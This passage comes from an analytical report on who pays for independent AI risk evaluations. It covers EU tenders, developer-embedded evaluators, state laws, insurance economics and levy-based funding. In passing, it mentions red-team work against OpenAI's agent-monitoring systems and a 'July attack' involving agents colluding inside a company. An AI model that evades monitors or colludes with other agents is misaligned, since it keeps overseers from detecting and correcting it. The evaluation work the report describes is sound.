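
Suppliers came forward for both risks that had no private specialist. This supports the missing-clients explanation, because the expertise was available once someone offered to pay for it. The evidence would be stronger if the tender had drawn new organisations into the field, but the known suppliers already existed. FAR.AI had already built its persuasion test, and Technopolis, a consultancy, had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Biology had the most experienced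 supplier, SecureBio, which calls the work its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI.

The application process also favoured established organisations. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders, advised any organisation with fewer than 15 people to apply with a partner and said that each bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. He complained that AI contracts routinely go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but not the subject, because AI safety groups don't apply. He had a commercial interest in attracting bidders, though he offered his help free. If he is right, suppliers sometimes seem scarce because AI safety groups lack people who can complete a tender application.

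Interacting agents and concentration of power, the two domains without a lot, offer a rough comparison with manipulation. Neither had a public buyer of this kind, and searches found no specialist emerging in either, as expected if the absence reflects missing clients. But both domains differ from manipulation in other ways, including who is responsible for the result and whether outsiders can see the relevant models. The sixth lot is for software that tests how an agent uses tools such as web browsers. An evaluator might adapt that software to test several agents together, but the lot doesn't create a client for the risks that arise between them.

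The budgets are also small. The €1.2 million sociotechnical project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, which works out to about €400,000 a year for five organisations and academics from two universities. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of the evaluator in the worked example. The two lots without a private specialist had the lowest budgets of the five risk lots, about a third below the average of the other three. A client with a budget this size can keep a few people working on a subject, but it can't sustain a full evaluator alone. Founders Pledge's two grants for manipulation, worth about half of that lot's budget, are some evidence of this.

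Nuclear risk gets an even smaller share of a client's money. The first lot provides €600,000 a year for six organisations to cover four kinds of weapon. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, as the specialist in all four. If a quarter of the money went to nuclear risk, it would get €150,000 a year, much less than METR's top advertised salary.

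### Who else might buy an assessment

Other possible clients have appeared since mid-2026, but most of them are interested in risks that already have evaluators.

| Possible client | What depends on the result | Neglected domains it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with embedded evaluators | Whether their safeguards and models behave as intended | Interacting agents used inside the company |
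| Companies in the White House accord | Whatever each company decides | Uncertain |
| Developers covered by Illinois law | Compliance with a yearly audit, from 2028 | Perhaps nuclear risk |
| Signatories of the EU Code | Compliance with the Code | Manipulation, and nuclear and radiological risk |
| Insurers | Whether to cover a loss, and at what price | Interacting agents, fraud |

OpenAI has matched Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to provide evaluators who will test safeguards and assess whether models act in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic is also in talks with METR and other non-profits that would fund smaller trials themselves. OpenAI said in October that it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. Searches found no later announcement that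 it had signed them.

Current work concentrates on loss of control. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about misaligned models in October and about automated AI research in November. All three projects draw on METR's speciality. Monitoring could reveal agents that collude inside a company, as in the July attack, but it doesn't test how different companies' agents behave together.

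Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before CNBC's report, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dispute could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators.

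The White House accord of late September is even less certain to create clients. It encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but is voluntary. CNBC reports that it is still unsettled who pays evaluators, what they can see and whom they report to. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring a biology tester it already uses.

A legal duty, such as the audit requirement in Illinois, would be a better source of clients. Auditors there will probably need help assessing risks from biological weapons and hacking, and perhaps from nuclear weapons, but a law about catastrophes doesn't create demand for testing whether chatbots make people lonely.

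California's two laws of September 2026 mainly affect the supply of evaluators. SB 813 lets organisations qualify as independent verifiers, and the second law creates a state registry of AI auditors. A licence makes an evaluator easier to hire, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hire one. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would also provide for such verifiers. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach and helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight evaluators would start "rubber-stamping" results to keep their customers.

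Governments also buy assessments, usually for national security. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 directing the US government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The order makes the government a powerful client for cyber specialists but does not create demand for evaluators in other domains.

The EU Code is the most promising source of clients for evaluators of manipulation risk, and perhaps of nuclear and radiological risk. But its call for outside evaluators depends on who counts as qualified, and the rules for deciding that were still unsettled a year after the Code appeared. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss independence and qualifications at a workshop planned for 15 July.

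The Commission looked for participants who had evaluated models or had a strong record of writing about how to govern such work. This makes sense, but a rule that required a long record would favour existing evaluators. Several organisations might meet it in biology, but perhaps none would in manipulation, where developers could then go on testing themselves. Counting relevant academic research would help a new evaluator get its first client.

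### What insurers would pay to know

An insurer loses money when a system it covers fails, so it has a direct reason to find out how likely failure is. But if the policy excludes a risk, the insurer has no more reason to test for it than anyone else.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Some insurers explicitly cover certain AI failures. Munich Re has insured against a model's performance declining over time since 2018, and Coalition offers help after deepfake attacks. Other insurers are adding clauses that exclude AI. Some older policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, so the insurer might have to pay for losses it never considered.

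Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions rather than signed contracts, and they treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit. They judge whether a risk is insurable by six conditions:

- Losses happen by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely and how severe they are.
- One customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Customers can afford the premium, and the insurer can accept it.
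- The insured person doesn't cause the loss on purpose.

The third condition is particularly difficult for AI, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The insurer should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

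so even a bad year will rarely cost more than about $120 million. If all the businesses use one model and fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

In the independent case, a $5 million evaluator pays for itself if its findings reduce claims by more than 5%. In the other case, the insurer may prefer to exclude the risk. Insurers did something similar with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the London insurance market Lloyd's required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered such losses.

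Of the five neglected domains, interacting agents come closest to meeting the six conditions. Some insurers already cover failures of autonomous systems, and a business can measure its losses if two agents empty an account. Insurers would still have to settle whose policy covers a loss when several companies' agents contribute to it. They might also pay for tests of whether a model helps with fraud, but they have little reason to fund tests of political persuasion, because people don't file claims when a chatbot changes their views.

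Insurers are unlikely to become clients in the domains where the harm would be greatest or most widespread. Nuclear attacks and a gradual loss of human influence are poor fits for insurance because the losses could be enormous and affect everyone at once. A coup is an even worse fit because the plotters cause the loss on purpose.

### Letting developers pay without choosing

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the worry of an evaluator about to publish an unfavourable report on a developer: "Is my business going to dry up?" The best-known cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s.

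Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the evaluators. MINT Research reports a similar rule, that "auditees can pay but not select".

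One contribution of $50 million would pay for ten evaluators of the size in the worked example, so half of it could cover all five neglected domains. The fund would also solve part of the public-good problem, because each developer would pay its share instead of waiting for a rival to pay.

Funding tests through contributions from developers works only if developers can't refuse to contribute. Under a voluntary scheme, a company could stay out and still benefit from better tests. Koivula and Tlaie would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading developers, and add charitable donations. A compulsory levy would need a law. It would be harder to avoid if it were based on total spending on AI computing rather than capital spending, because a developer that rents computing power from another company may have little capital spending of its own.

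Competitors that pool money can also run into antitrust law. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent non-profit that takes advice from civil society as well as industry. They point to the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran. But contributors could still influence which risks the fund considers worth testing. If they preferred domains with mature tests, the fund would give more money to biology and hacking and leave the gaps unfilled. Reserving a share of its money for domains without a specialist evaluator would prevent this.

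Koivula and Tlaie would also require evaluators that work with only one company to rotate after a set period, as British rules require of listed companies' auditors. This is sensible where several evaluators can do the work, but in a domain with only one specialist, rotation would leave the developer with nobody to hire next. Five domains have no specialist.

Government money would remove the developer's influence over payment. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". But public budgets are unreliable. Founders Pledge thinks political support for the UK institute has weakened, and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, has described most EU member states as "almost broke" when it comes to enforcing the AI Act. Government money also doesn't protect an evaluator's independence when the government's own conduct is in question, as it could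 be in a test for concentration of power.

Donations let evaluators avoid taking money from developers or the state. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called donations unpredictable and insufficient. Given METR's $71 million, "insufficient" seems too strong for autonomy, though it still describes the other domains. Donors also choose which risks to fund work on, and so far they have mostly chosen risks that already have evaluators.

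None of these funding sources requires a developer to give evaluators access to its models or act on their findings. A well-funded evaluator of interacting agents would still have to persuade rival companies to take part, and a fund that paid for manipulation tests couldn't make OpenAI track the risk. A levy would work better alongside a law that gave the chosen evaluators access and required developers to respond publicly to their findings.
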